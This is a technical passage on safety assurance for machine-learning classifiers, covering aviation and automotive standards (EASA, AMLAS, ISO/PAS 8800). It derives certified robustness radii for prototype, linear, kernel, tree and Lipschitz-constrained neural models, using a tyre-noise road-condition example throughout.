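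Choosing a technique belongs in category 4 because engineers do it to prevent a weakness. A suitable technique removes one possible cause, such as a model that cannot represent the task or one that magnifies noise, but other causes remain, including gaps in the training data and errors in the labels. Burton therefore requires evidence from categories 1 and 2 to confirm that each design-time measure worked. In Burton's pedestrian-detection example, one cause of missed pedestrians is the sensitivity of deep neural networks to minor input changes. The countermeasure is adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs, and the team must then measure the resulting robustness.

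C1 is a theorem, so no test can refute it, and a test result that contradicted it would point to a programming error. Confirmation still requires measurements to show that the theorem is relevant, which here means supporting C2 and C3.

Burton describes the step from test results to the real failure rate as a "leap of faith" that engineers should make as small as possible. An inherent property can reduce this leap by showing that the model will behave similarly on untested inputs close to a tested one. Burton also asks for a clear correlation between the measured property and the failures that matter for safety. A robustness score averaged over dry and wet roads would therefore be poor evidence, because much of it would reflect the harmless error.

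Burton introduces design-time measures as a remedy for when the other three categories do not convince, although a team has to choose a technique before it can measure anything. The order matters little in practice, since Burton expects teams to repeat the cycle several times. A team should therefore be prepared to change its technique when the measurements are bad, and an assessor can ask what result would have led it to do so.

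### AMLAS: a recorded justification

AMLAS requires developers to justify their choice of technique, but it does not require a generalisation bound. Developers must decide which form of model is most effective at meeting the safety requirements, and "the rationale shall be recorded in the model development log". The rationale can rest on expert knowledge and earlier experience. For example, AMLAS suggests that decision trees may suit medical prognosis better than neural networks when there are few input variables, because clinicians can understand the basis for each decision. AMLAS relies on held-out tests and independent verification to assess performance on new data.

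A log entry that reads "others have used this model successfully" would satisfy the AMLAS wording, as it does in the stop-sign example. An argument from inherent properties goes further than AMLAS requires, and it fits naturally under the claim that the type of model is appropriate.

AMLAS is voluntary guidance whose first version dates from February 2021. The claim about the type of model is still in the 2025 journal version by Paterson and colleagues, who report that the method has supported guidance for defence, healthcare and the car industry. AMLAS is mainly for conventional supervised learning, and they note that generative systems such as large language models are not their primary concern.

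### EASA: a justification and a bound

EASA asks for much more. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, contains numbered objectives for the learning process, several of which use the terms bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains because a family of models is too simple for the task, and variance is how much the trained model changes when the training data change. The right-hand column of the table gives an assessment of how much an argument from the technique can contribute to each objective.

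| Objective | What the applicant should provide | What the technique can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Requirements for choosing the model family and learning algorithm, with acceptable levels of bias, variance, stability and robustness | The reasons for the choice |
| LM-04 | "Quantifiable generalisation bounds" | A bound derived from the complexity of the family, if the family is simple enough |
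| LM-07-SL | A model family chosen with regard to bias and variance | Low variance, if the family is simple |
| LM-12 | Verification that the trained model is stable throughout the operating domain | A proof that also covers the inputs between the tests |
| LM-13 | Verification in adverse conditions, including adversarial inputs and inputs from outside the expected distribution | Something for small changes, little for unfamiliar inputs |
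| LM-14 | Confirmation of the LM-04 bounds on test data | Nothing, as this has to be a measurement |

LM-07-SL favours techniques like AGLVQ. EASA allows an applicant to select a simpler model with higher bias as long as it meets the performance targets, reasoning that simpler models are easier to train and explain and may generalise better. Under LM-02, the disturbances in the stability requirement should represent the operating domain, so an applicant cannot choose a small δ just to make the requirement easier to meet. EASA does not accept systems that continue to learn in operation, which helps the applicant because the model used in flight is the same one that passed the tests.

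LM-04 is the most ambitious objective in the table. EASA acknowledges that for large models such as neural networks, bounds based on the complexity of the model family are often too large to be useful unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. It suggests that in the meantime applicants obtain a bound from a large separate test set. This satisfies the objective, but it is a direct measurement of one trained model, which is Burton's category 1. It does not support the claim that the technique generalises well, and the applicant has to check the bound again after retraining.

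Galibert and colleagues, whose project aimed to help applicants meet these objectives, list misunderstood bounds as a significant pitfall. Some norm-based measures, such as the overall size of a model's weights, correlate negatively with generalisation, so models that score better on them tend to do worse on new data. An applicant who offers small weights as evidence should therefore show that smaller weights go with better generalisation for the models in question.

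EASA also sets out which objectives an applicant must revisit after a change. When a component moves to a new application, all the learning objectives apply again, including LM-04. When the same trained model moves to different hardware, EASA expects no change to the learning objectives, but the applicant must repeat the implementation work. This fits the distinction between levels, since new hardware affects the signal chain but not the family or the trained parameters.

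### European aviation rules in late 2026

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is now turning it into rules. According to a timeline in its briefing for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026), the agency published notice of proposed amendment NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. EASA says the notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second notice, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the regulations for each aviation domain.

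EASA (2026) opened a third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August 2026. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. In the September briefing, EASA still described both the third issue and the specifications as proposals. An applicant in late 2026 should therefore treat LM-04 as the regulator's stated expectation, and agree early with EASA on what kind of bound it will accept. The briefing suggests that authorities ask how a developer verifies that a model has the required "generalisation and robustness properties", a question the developer could answer with tests alone.

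The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has called for stricter limits on the choice of technique. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes it as considering "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. That view would count against most neural networks, however good their test results, and favour models whose prototypes or rules an engineer can read.

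The aviation industry has been drafting its own process standard, ED-324/ARP6983, through a joint group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE. It could give applicants an agreed way to meet the regulator's objectives. EASA's September briefing does not mention the standard, so an applicant who wants to rely on it should first ask whether EASA will accept it.

### Road vehicles, general industry and space

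Burton wrote in 2022 that the first standards for machine learning in safety-critical systems were still being developed, and named ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469. Both appeared in 2024. ISO/PAS 8800 covers road vehicles, so it would be the obvious standard to use in a new version of the tyre-noise case. It has a clause on selecting AI technologies and design measures, so a carmaker should expect to explain its choice of technique. It is a publicly available specification, which may later become a full ISO standard, so a safety case should cite the edition it follows.

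ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers functional safety and AI across industries. As an ISO technical report, it sets no requirements, including any to provide a justification or a bound. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS, 2024) has a machine-learning handbook for European space projects. ECSS handbooks are also advisory, so this one requires neither a justification nor a bound. It covers robustness to input variation and the robustness of a closed loop in which a neural network controls a system. In a closed loop, each output of the network affects its next input, so small errors can build up even if every single output changes only slightly. The handbook also describes a safety cage, which separates warning states from catastrophic ones. In Burton's terms, a cage that intervenes in a warning state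 is an operation-time measure, and it can protect the system even when the argument from the technique is wrong.

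## Deriving robustness from the form of a simple model

Whichever standard applies, the rewritten tyre-noise case needs a proof of C1, the claim that changing the features by δ decibels changes the distance to a fixed prototype by at most δ. The proof takes two lines, and extending it to a guarantee about the label takes slightly more work. The same steps show which other simple models support such a claim.

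### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the largest factor by which f can magnify the distance between two inputs:

L = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖

The supremum, or least upper bound, is taken over all pairs of different inputs. If L = 3, a change of 0.1 in the input changes the output by at most 0.3. If f has a jump, two inputs on either side of it can be arbitrarily close while their outputs stay apart, so f has no finite Lipschitz constant.

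The distance to a fixed prototype w has L = 1. This follows from the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

‖(x + δ) − w‖ ≤ ‖x − w‖ + ‖δ‖

‖x − w‖ ≤ ‖(x + δ) − w‖ + ‖δ‖

The first line shows that a change δ cannot increase the distance by more than ‖δ‖, and the second shows that it cannot reduce the distance by more than that. Together they prove C1 for every norm and every prototype, and therefore for every training set. C1 would be false if it referred to the squared distance, which GLVQ often uses in training. For example, at a distance of 50, a step of 0.1 can change the squared distance by 10.

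A small Lipschitz constant is not enough to make a classifier robust, because dividing every score by 100 makes the constant 100 times smaller without changing any label.

If a model's score changes by at most L per unit of input change, and the score has to change by more than m before the label changes, then no input change smaller than m/L can change the label. Here m is the margin and m/L is a certified radius. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) defines the robustness radius as the size of the smallest change that leads to a wrong class, and a certificate as a lower bound on that radius. A certificate far below the true radius is safe but wasteful, because engineers will treat sound inputs as doubtful.

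### The hypothesis margin

Suppose a recording is 3.0 from the nearest prototype of its own class and 5.0 from the nearest prototype of any other class, and a disturbance moves it by less than 1.0. By C1, the first distance stays below 4.0. Every prototype of another class was at least 5.0 away, so all of them stay more than 4.0 away. The nearest prototype therefore still belongs to the same class, and the certified radius is 1.0. In general, with d⁺ and d⁻ for the two distances, the radius is

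r = (d⁻ − d⁺) / 2

The difference is halved because one disturbance can take the recording away from the first prototype and towards the second.

This quantity is the hypothesis margin. It was originally defined as the distance that all the prototypes can move, in any directions, without changing the label of the input. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, proved that the formula gives this distance and that no smaller change to the input can alter the label. The second result follows from the first because moving the input by δ has the same effect on the distances as moving every prototype by −δ. The proof holds for any norm and for seminorms, which may give some nonzero changes a size of zero. Computing the margin takes one extra arithmetic operation after classification.

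The true distance to the boundary can be larger. For the Euclidean norm, Kaden, Reuss and Villmann (2026), in *Geometric-analytical Generation of Counterfactuals for Prototype-based Classifiers*, give an exact formula for the distance from an input to the boundary between two prototypes. If D is the distance between the prototypes, it amounts to

s = (d⁻² − d⁺²) / (2D)

For distances of 3.0 and 5.0, this is 8/D. If the recording lies directly between the two prototypes, D is 8 and the exact distance is 1.0, the same as the hypothesis margin. If the correct prototype lies directly between the recording and the other prototype, D is 2 and the exact distance is 4.0. With more than two prototypes, engineers can compare the nearest correct prototype with each prototype of another class and take the smallest s as the certified radius.

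Neither formula shows that the label is right. A wet recording that is 3.0 from a "dry" prototype and 5.0 from a "not dry" one also has a certified radius of 1.0.

### A threshold rule with a moving prototype

The tyre-noise classifier compares a single distance with a threshold, so the margin is the difference between them. If the threshold is 4.0 and a wet sample is 4.6 from the dry prototype, the margin is 0.6, and no smaller change to the features can produce a false "dry". This margin is exact, because a change of 0.6 straight towards the prototype reaches the threshold.

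In AGLVQ, the prototype also moves with the measured speed. If a speed error moves the prototype by v while noise moves the features by δ, the new distance is at least ‖x − w‖ − ‖δ‖ − ‖v‖. A speed error that moves the prototype by 0.5 therefore leaves the wet sample a margin of only 0.1. In the worked case, the polynomial's Lipschitz constant with respect to speed was about 0.15 decibels per km/h at the slow end of the operating domain, so an error of little more than 3 km/h is enough to move the prototype that far. An assessor who considered only microphone noise would calculate a margin six times as large as the real one.

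The label still jumps at the threshold, as in the worked case, so the claim that "small changes cannot cause large changes in the output" holds only for the distance. Choosing another technique would not remove the jump, because any classifier that uses both labels has a boundary. The distance shows how close each recording is to that boundary, so engineers can count the doubtful ones, as C3 requires. A chassis control that responded gradually to the distance, instead of switching when the label changes, would avoid the jump.

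### Covering the step from sound to features

These radii are measured in feature space, but disturbances enter earlier, in the signal. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves that if a conversion φ has the Lipschitz constant L around an input x, and the classifier keeps its label within a distance ε of φ(x), then the conversion and classifier together keep the label within ε/L of x. This holds because an input change of at most ε/L changes the features by at most ε. If the conversion can magnify a disturbance twentyfold, the remaining 0.1 in the features corresponds to only 0.005 in the signal.

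For tyre noise, the conversion to decibels needs care. The level of a frequency band is 10 log₁₀ E, where E is its energy. Adding one unit of noise energy to a band with E = 100 raises the level by 0.04 decibels, but adding it to a band with E = 1 raises the level by 3 decibels. This effect grows without limit as E approaches zero, so the conversion has no finite Lipschitz constant. Engineers can make it finite by adding a positive constant to the energy before taking the logarithm, or by showing that the energy never falls below some positive minimum in the operating domain. Quiet recordings are the worst case, which again suggests that robustness is weakest at low speeds.

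Some designs use a neural network to compute features and then compare those features with prototypes. An unconstrained network can turn a tiny input change into a huge feature change, which makes the certificate worthless for the original input. Khan and colleagues trained networks with a penalty for magnifying random noise. On the MNIST digits, prototypes combined with such a network kept about 53% accuracy under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.20, while all the models with unconstrained networks practically collapsed. The penalty covers only the noise samples drawn in training, so this robustness is measured, not proved. Reducing L also brings the features closer together and shrinks the margins, so a smaller L does not necessarily give a larger radius.

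### Are prototype methods robust?

The experiments contradict a safety-case claim as general as "prototype methods are robust". The 2019 study by Saralajew and colleagues, the source of the attack accuracies in the background section, also recorded the smallest change with which an attack succeeded on each image. The table gives the median size of these changes over the MNIST test images, using the most effective attack for each image.

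| Model | L2 change | L∞ change | Pixels changed (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 1.5 | 0.12 | 19 |
| GLVQ, 1 prototype per digit | 1.5 | 0.11 | 22 |
| GLVQ, 128 prototypes per digit | 2.1 | 0.19 | 32 |
| GMLVQ, 1 prototype per digit | 0.5 | 0.03 | 3 |
| GMLVQ, 49 prototypes per digit | 0.6 | 0.04 | 6 |
| GTLVQ, 1 prototype per digit | 2.1 | 0.17 | 34 |

With one prototype per digit, GLVQ was no harder to fool than the ordinary network under L2 changes. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that distances change slowly but not that the margins are large. A single prototype has to represent every way of writing a digit, so many images are almost as close to another digit's prototype as to their own. More prototypes per digit fit this variety better and give larger margins. The comparison is slightly unfair to GLVQ, because misclassified images count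 as a distance of zero in the median and the one-prototype model misclassified 17% of the unaltered images.

GMLVQ did far worse because it measures distance after a learned transformation Ω, as ‖Ω(x − w)‖. The theorem still holds if we measure the disturbance δ the same way, as ‖Ωδ‖, but attackers and noise change the original image. If Ω can stretch a change by a factor of up to σ, a margin of r after the transformation guarantees a radius of only r/σ in the original image. For example, with σ = 5, transformed distances of 3.0 and 5.0 give a certified radius of 0.2 instead of 1.0. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that GMLVQ tends to collapse some dimensions of the data, which helps it separate the classes but can leave directions in which a small change has a large effect.

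GTLVQ supports this explanation. Its prototypes are flat surfaces that approximate the variation within a class, and it measures the distance from an image to the nearest point on the surface. This also involves a projection, but the projection can never lengthen a change, so the margin also holds for the original image. The tyre-noise team's choice of plain Euclidean distance therefore matters for its argument. If the team switched to GMLVQ, which did well on tread depth, it would have to limit σ and include that limit in the claim.

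### The loss and the distance in training

The loss also affects robustness. RSLVQ, a probabilistic relative of GLVQ, uses prototypes and squared Euclidean distances but has a different training loss. Saralajew and colleagues compared the two in 2020, again on MNIST. In the table, the lower figure of each range is the error an attack achieved, and the upper figure is the limit proved from the hypothesis margin. RSLVQ has no proved limit.

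| Model | Distance | Error on unaltered images | L∞ up to 0.1 | L∞ up to 0.3 | L2 up to 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | L∞ | 3.7% | 6.4–6.7% | 16–21% | not reported |
| GLVQ | L2 | 4.2% | 18–97% | 89–100% | 32–66% |
| RSLVQ | L2 | 1.7% | at least 94% | 100% | at least 84% |

RSLVQ was the most accurate model on unaltered images, but attacks with an L∞ size of 0.3 always succeeded against it. Reducing the GLVQ loss, which compares the distances to the right and the nearest wrong prototype, enlarges the hypothesis margin. RSLVQ instead converts the squared distances into probabilities and uses the cross-entropy loss, which is close to zero once the right class has a probability near 1. Saralajew and colleagues note that this makes RSLVQ very similar to the classification layer of a neural network and does not guarantee robustness.

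With two prototypes, RSLVQ can have a low loss even when the margin is tiny. If d⁻² − d⁺² = 10, it gives the right class a probability of 99.995%. By the exact formula, the example is 2.5 from the boundary if the prototypes are 2 apart, but only 0.05 from it if they are 100 apart. The probability and the cross-entropy loss are the same in both cases. GLVQ instead uses (d⁺² − d⁻²)/(d⁺² + d⁻²). For an example on the line through the prototypes, this is about −0.69 in the first case and −0.002 in the second. The second value is just below zero, where misclassification begins, so training continues to improve the margin.

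The contrast between 16% and 100% exaggerates the effect of the loss, because that GLVQ model also measures distance in the same norm as the attack. The Euclidean GLVQ model is a fairer comparison. Under L∞ changes of 0.1, its error is 18%, against 94% for RSLVQ, but its error rises to 89% under changes of 0.3. Both the loss and the choice of distance therefore strongly affect robustness.

The upper limits show how much of this robustness one can prove. They are close to the attack results if the model and the claim both use the L∞ norm. They are much looser for the Euclidean model, and converting between norms makes them worse. A change of 0.1 to all 784 pixels has an L2 size of 2.8, which exceeds the margin of nearly every image. The team should decide which disturbances matter before choosing a distance to match. A tighter analysis also helps. Khan and colleagues report that Voráček and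 Hein (2022) used one to raise the certified accuracy of prototype classifiers by about 6% for L2 changes of 1.58.

Guarantees for prototype models are useful only on tasks that the models can perform. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the L∞ version of GLVQ misclassified 59% of the unaltered images. Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what a photograph shows. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) later introduced a shallow prototype model that outperforms others of its kind and has provable robustness guarantees. The guarantees extend to shallow radial-basis-function classifiers, which also score an input by its distance from learned centres.

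### The price of rejecting doubtful inputs

A system can use the hypothesis margin while it runs by rejecting every input with a margin below some limit ε. If an input passes, every other input within ε of it has the same label, so the check catches every attack that changes the label by altering the input by less than ε. It also rejects unaltered inputs near a boundary. In the 2020 experiments, a limit of 0.3 falsely rejected 20% of the MNIST test images, and a limit of 0.1 about 6%. The model had misclassified some of these images anyway, so rejecting them was no loss.

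Whether a 20% rejection rate is acceptable depends on what the system does with a rejected input. The tyre-noise system can fall back on "not dry". It does not need a separate check, because rejecting every "dry" result with less than 2 decibels to spare is the same as lowering the threshold by 2 decibels. A system such as emergency braking, which has no safe fallback, would probably be unusable if it rejected a fifth of its inputs.

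### Linear models and support vector machines

The ten-input model in the background section was linear, f(x) = a·x + b. In a linear classifier, the sign of this score determines the class. The score's Lipschitz constant depends only on the weights. It is the L2 norm of a for L2 changes and the sum of the absolute weights for L∞ changes. With two weights, 3 and 4, the constants are 5 and 7 respectively. An input with a score of 5 is therefore exactly 5/5 = 1.0 from the boundary in the L2 norm and 5/7 ≈ 0.71 in the L∞ norm.

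Linear models are thus very easy to certify, but they are not necessarily robust. Suppose a model takes 784-pixel images and each weight is 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in its worst direction shifts the score by 7.84. These small effects add up, so the more inputs a model has, the more engineers should worry about L∞ disturbances. Unless the design limits the weights, as it does in the ten-input model, engineers have to recalculate the bound after each training run.

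A basic support vector machine (SVM) is a linear model trained to place its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (2026) studies a variant that replaces each training example with a ball of radius ρ and is trained to classify the whole ball correctly. In the worst case, a disturbance of size ρ lowers the score by ρ‖a‖, where a is the model's weight vector. With ‖a‖ = 5 and ρ = 0.1, an example needs a score of at least 1.5, instead of the usual 1, for zero loss. This favours robustness around the training examples, but a new input can still fall close to the boundary, so the evidence for a safety case is the distribution of margins on held-out data.

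Kernel machines, which include the non-linear SVMs, compare the input with every training example xᵢ and add up weighted similarities:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

A common choice for K is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²), where σ is now the width of the kernel. Its steepest slope is about 0.61/σ, so the Lipschitz constant of f is at most 0.61/σ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients αᵢ. The bound is valid but often very loose, because positive and negative terms largely cancel in f but not in this sum.

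The formula can also mislead a designer. It is correct, but training chooses new coefficients whenever the kernel's width changes. The formula suggests that a wider kernel makes a model more robust, whereas *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which narrower kernels were more robust.

Yadav and colleagues found that kernel machines generally lost accuracy more slowly under attack than neural networks with ordinary training, but that kernel machines differed just as much from each other. They tested the models on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, with attacks that could change each pixel by up to 40/255 (about 0.16). Among the machines with a Gaussian kernel, the one with logistic loss still classified 73.4% of images correctly, compared with 16.2% for the SVM and 12.5% for the one with squared loss. Two neural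 networks trained on attacked images reached 28.0% and 20.1%. However, the logistic model was less accurate on unaltered images than almost all the others.

The logistic loss is a form of cross-entropy, the loss used in RSLVQ, whose prototypes were so fragile. An engineer therefore cannot rank losses by robustness without considering the model. These accuracies are only upper limits, because Yadav and colleagues have no certificate for kernel machines and used attacks designed mainly for neural networks. They checked with a second type of attack, which does not use the model's gradients, and found misleadingly good results only for one approximate variant. They also cite an earlier study that found that Gaussian SVMs were not robust, and their own comparison with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 gave mixed results.

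One of their results closely matches the experience with GMLVQ. Recursive Feature Machines are kernel machines that repeatedly learn a matrix for stretching the input space. More rounds of this feature learning reduced robustness, even though feature learning often improved accuracy on unaltered images.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores all its training examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. It is a prototype classifier with every example as a prototype, so the hypothesis margin applies unchanged. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) extends the result to learned distances. If a disturbance δ changes any distance by at most κ‖δ‖, the label stays the same whenever the nearest example of any other class is more than 2κ‖δ‖ farther from the input than the nearest example of the predicted class. For Euclidean distance, κ is 1.

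Many systems take a vote among the k nearest examples. The set of voters cannot change while 2κ‖δ‖ is smaller than the gap between the distances to the k-th and (k+1)-th nearest examples. This condition is sufficient but often far too strict. If k = 5 and the fifth and sixth neighbours are at distances of 2.0 and 2.1, it guarantees a radius of only 0.05, even if the twenty nearest examples all have the same label and the vote is not close to changing.

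The single-neighbour rule is weak because it depends on individual examples. One wet recording mislabelled "dry" creates a region around itself in which the classifier outputs "dry", possibly with a large margin. Voting reduces this risk, and so does GLVQ, which condenses many examples into a few prototypes. Saralajew and colleagues cite figures for a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST, which had an error of 3.4% on unaltered images and 27% under L∞ changes of up to 0.1. The proved upper limit on the error for the L∞ version of GLVQ was 6.7%, though nobody had trained or tuned the nearest-neighbour classifier for robustness.

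### Decision trees and their ensembles

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the high band is below 26 decibels, and outputs a constant at the end of each path. Its score therefore jumps at every split and has no finite Lipschitz constant, so two nearly identical inputs can score 0.95 and 0.05. A prototype classifier's label also jumps, but the distance shows when an input is close to a jump.

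A single tree is nevertheless easy to certify. Each path corresponds to a box in the feature space, and the certified radius is the distance from the input to the nearest box with a different label. Suppose a tree outputs "dry" if the low band is below 45 decibels and the high band is below 26. The recording at (41, 23) is 4 decibels below the first limit and 3 below the second, so no change smaller than 3 decibels can alter its label.

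Most practical systems add up the outputs of many trees, as in gradient boosting, or average them, as in a random forest. An ensemble still divides the input space into a finite number of regions with constant output, but the number can be enormous. With 64 features and ten thresholds for each, there are 11⁶⁴ combinations of intervals. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for label changes close to about 2,200 test points of a published model. An existing tool found 258. In 35 of these, the nearby training data contained both labels, so a change was expected. In 137, all the nearby training data had the same label, which suggests that the model was at fault. The other 86 were inconclusive.

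Chandra and colleagues also searched for what they call glitches, where the output switches and then switches back as one feature rises steadily. An admissions model with a glitch might reject students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. In a breast-cancer model they trained on public data, the predicted risk dropped sharply and recovered within a tiny range of a feature describing the shape of cell boundaries. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. Chandra and colleagues prove that, for a function with Lipschitz constant L, the size of each swing divided by the width of the glitch is at most L/2. The distance in the tyre-noise classifier therefore cannot swing by more than half a decibel and back within one decibel. Trees have no such limit, and the search found glitches in almost every model.

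Because the number of regions is finite, a solver can in principle search them all. Chandra and colleagues prove that finding glitches is NP-complete, as is checking robustness, so the worst cases probably take exponential time. In practice, their tool handled most ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 within about an hour and a half. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports robustness checks that took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, with random forests about ten times slower than boosted trees. The time grew exponentially with model size. An engineer who wants to rely on verification should therefore limit the number and depth of the trees before training.

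Other questions require searching the whole input space instead of the areas around test points. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts the regions in which changing only chosen features can shift the output by more than a set amount. The method guarantees the accuracy of the count at a stated confidence, and was tested on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees. If the tyre-noise team used boosted trees, it could choose the measured speed as the feature and find out where a speed error alone might produce "dry". However, the count gives every region the same weight, regardless of how often cars encounter it, if at all.

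The choice of norm matters for trees too. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) provides certificates for tree ensembles, with change measured by the paths an input takes through the trees. According to the paper, these certificates do not guarantee robustness to arbitrary changes in the raw input. A claim of robustness to microphone noise would need a separate argument about how much the noise can change the paths.

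An ensemble can be robust despite its jumps if its developers train it for robustness. The table compares GLVQ with robustly trained boosted trees on three tabular datasets, using results from Saralajew and colleagues. Each cell gives the error on unaltered data, followed by the proved upper limit on the error under L∞ changes of the stated size.

| Task | Allowed change | GLVQ | Robust boosted trees |
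|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.0%, 7.3% | 0.7%, 6.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 25.3%, 31.8% | 27.3%, 35.7% |
| RNA sequences | 0.025 | 7.8%, 21.4% | 6.9%, 21.4% |

Neither technique is clearly better. Their proved limits for breast cancer differ by the equivalent of one test sample in 137, and the GLVQ figures come from the best of several training runs. The two techniques do lead to different safety arguments. With GLVQ, the team can prove before training that distances change slowly, and then only has to measure the margins. With trees, the inherent property is that a solver can check the finished model, so the team can claim robustness only after it has the solver's result, and must run the solver again whenever it retrains.

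## Establishing robustness for neural networks

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds offsets and applies a non-linear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The distance to a prototype has a Lipschitz constant of 1 whatever the training data, but a standard network's constant has no limit fixed in advance, because training can produce weights of any size. Engineers therefore cannot say anything useful about the network's robustness before training. To establish robustness, they can build a limit on the constant into the layers, verify the trained network, or use the network to classify many noisy copies of each input and take the most common result.

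### How layer factors multiply

The Lipschitz constant of a network is no larger than the product of the constants of its layers, because each layer can magnify a change already magnified by the layer before it. If three layers can each at most triple the size of a change, together they can magnify it at most 27 times.

Suppose such a network scores a wet recording 2.7 points higher for "not dry" than for "dry". A disturbance has to close this gap to change the label, and it can do so by lowering one score and raising the other at the same time. If the pair of scores moves by a distance t, the gap can shrink by up to √2·t. The certified radius is therefore

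r = 2.7 / (√2 × 27) ≈ 0.07

With a factor of 1 in every layer and the same gap, the radius would be 2.7/√2 ≈ 1.9.

In practice, reducing the constant also reduces the gap. For example, dividing each layer's weights by 3 and adjusting the offsets to match reduces the constant from 27 to 1 and the gap from 2.7 to 0.1, so the radius is still 0.07. A larger radius requires changing the weights in some other way, and the data limit how large it can be. If a dry and a wet recording are 2.0 apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than 2.0, because an input within both radii would need two labels.

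The product can also overestimate the true constant. Suppose one layer triples the first of two numbers and divides the second by three, and the next layer does the reverse. The product bound is 9, but the two layers together leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, warn that the bound can be so loose that the certified radius becomes extremely small. Better methods of calculation give tighter bounds, but the bounds for ordinary networks are still large. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports a certified bound of 140.6 for an ordinary network on the MNIST digits, compared with about 10 for two networks trained under a constraint. The constrained networks were slightly more accurate, though MNIST is an easy dataset and the constraint reduces accuracy on harder ones.

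### Building the limit into the layers

In a 1-Lipschitz network, no layer can magnify a change, so the product is at most 1. Designers prefer to use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input and preserve all distances. Dividing each weight matrix by its largest stretching factor would also keep the product at or below 1, but it weakens every other direction. For example, a layer with factors of 3 and 0.3 would end up with 1 and 0.1. After three such layers, a difference along the weaker direction would shrink to a thousandth of its original size and could hardly affect the scores.

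LipNeXt, designed by Hu and colleagues, combines orthogonal matrices with a non-linear function that takes the absolute value of some of its inputs. Most image networks combine neighbouring pixels by convolution, which slides a small grid of weights over the image. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if the grid has exactly one non-zero weight, either 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, reverses its sign, so LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts. It also leaves out attention, the main mechanism in transformers, because attention has no straightforward Lipschitz limit.

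This route supports a claim about the technique. A tyre-noise team could state before training that changing the network's input by δ changes the gap between two scores by at most √2·δ. After training, the team would have to measure the gaps on held-out recordings, as in C3 of the rewritten case. If it retrained the network, this bound would still hold, but it would have to measure the gaps again.

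An assessor should also check that the deployed weights satisfy the constraint. LipNeXt's training algorithm approximates its updates, restores orthogonality only once per pass through the training data, and uses low-precision numbers. If rounding allowed each matrix to stretch changes by 0.1%, the 96 multiplications in a network of 32 blocks could magnify a change by about 10%. Engineers can avoid this problem by measuring the factor by which each final matrix can stretch a change, and using the product of these factors instead of 1.

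A certificate requires only one forward pass, meaning one run of the network on the input, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of such designs. The main drawback is lower accuracy. When Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt's largest version, which has two billion parameters, for an L2 radius of 0.14, it correctly classifies 57% of unaltered images from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they train it for a radius of 1.0, this falls to 41%.

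### Monotone networks

Designers can also constrain the direction in which the output changes, instead of the size of the change. A network is monotone in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. Every trained model is guaranteed to have this property if all weights between that input and the output are non-negative and the activation functions, such as ReLU, never fall as their input rises.

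The constraint gives no certified radius, because the output can still rise steeply, but it can let a few tests cover more inputs. In the worked case, three tyres on a wet road differed only in the low-band feature. The new and worn tyres were both safely outside the "dry" region, but the half-worn tyre fell inside it. If the score for "not dry" could never fall as that feature rose, the half-worn tyre would score at least as high as the lower of the other two, and testing the extremes would be enough. The team would need a physical reason to expect this pattern, because more training data cannot correct a wrong constraint.

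Engineers should not expect ordinary training to produce monotone networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on an annual contest in which the organisers run verification tools on a common set of problems. One group of these problems contained 50 questions about monotonicity in networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, and four tools found a counterexample for every question.

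### Training that encourages robustness without proving it

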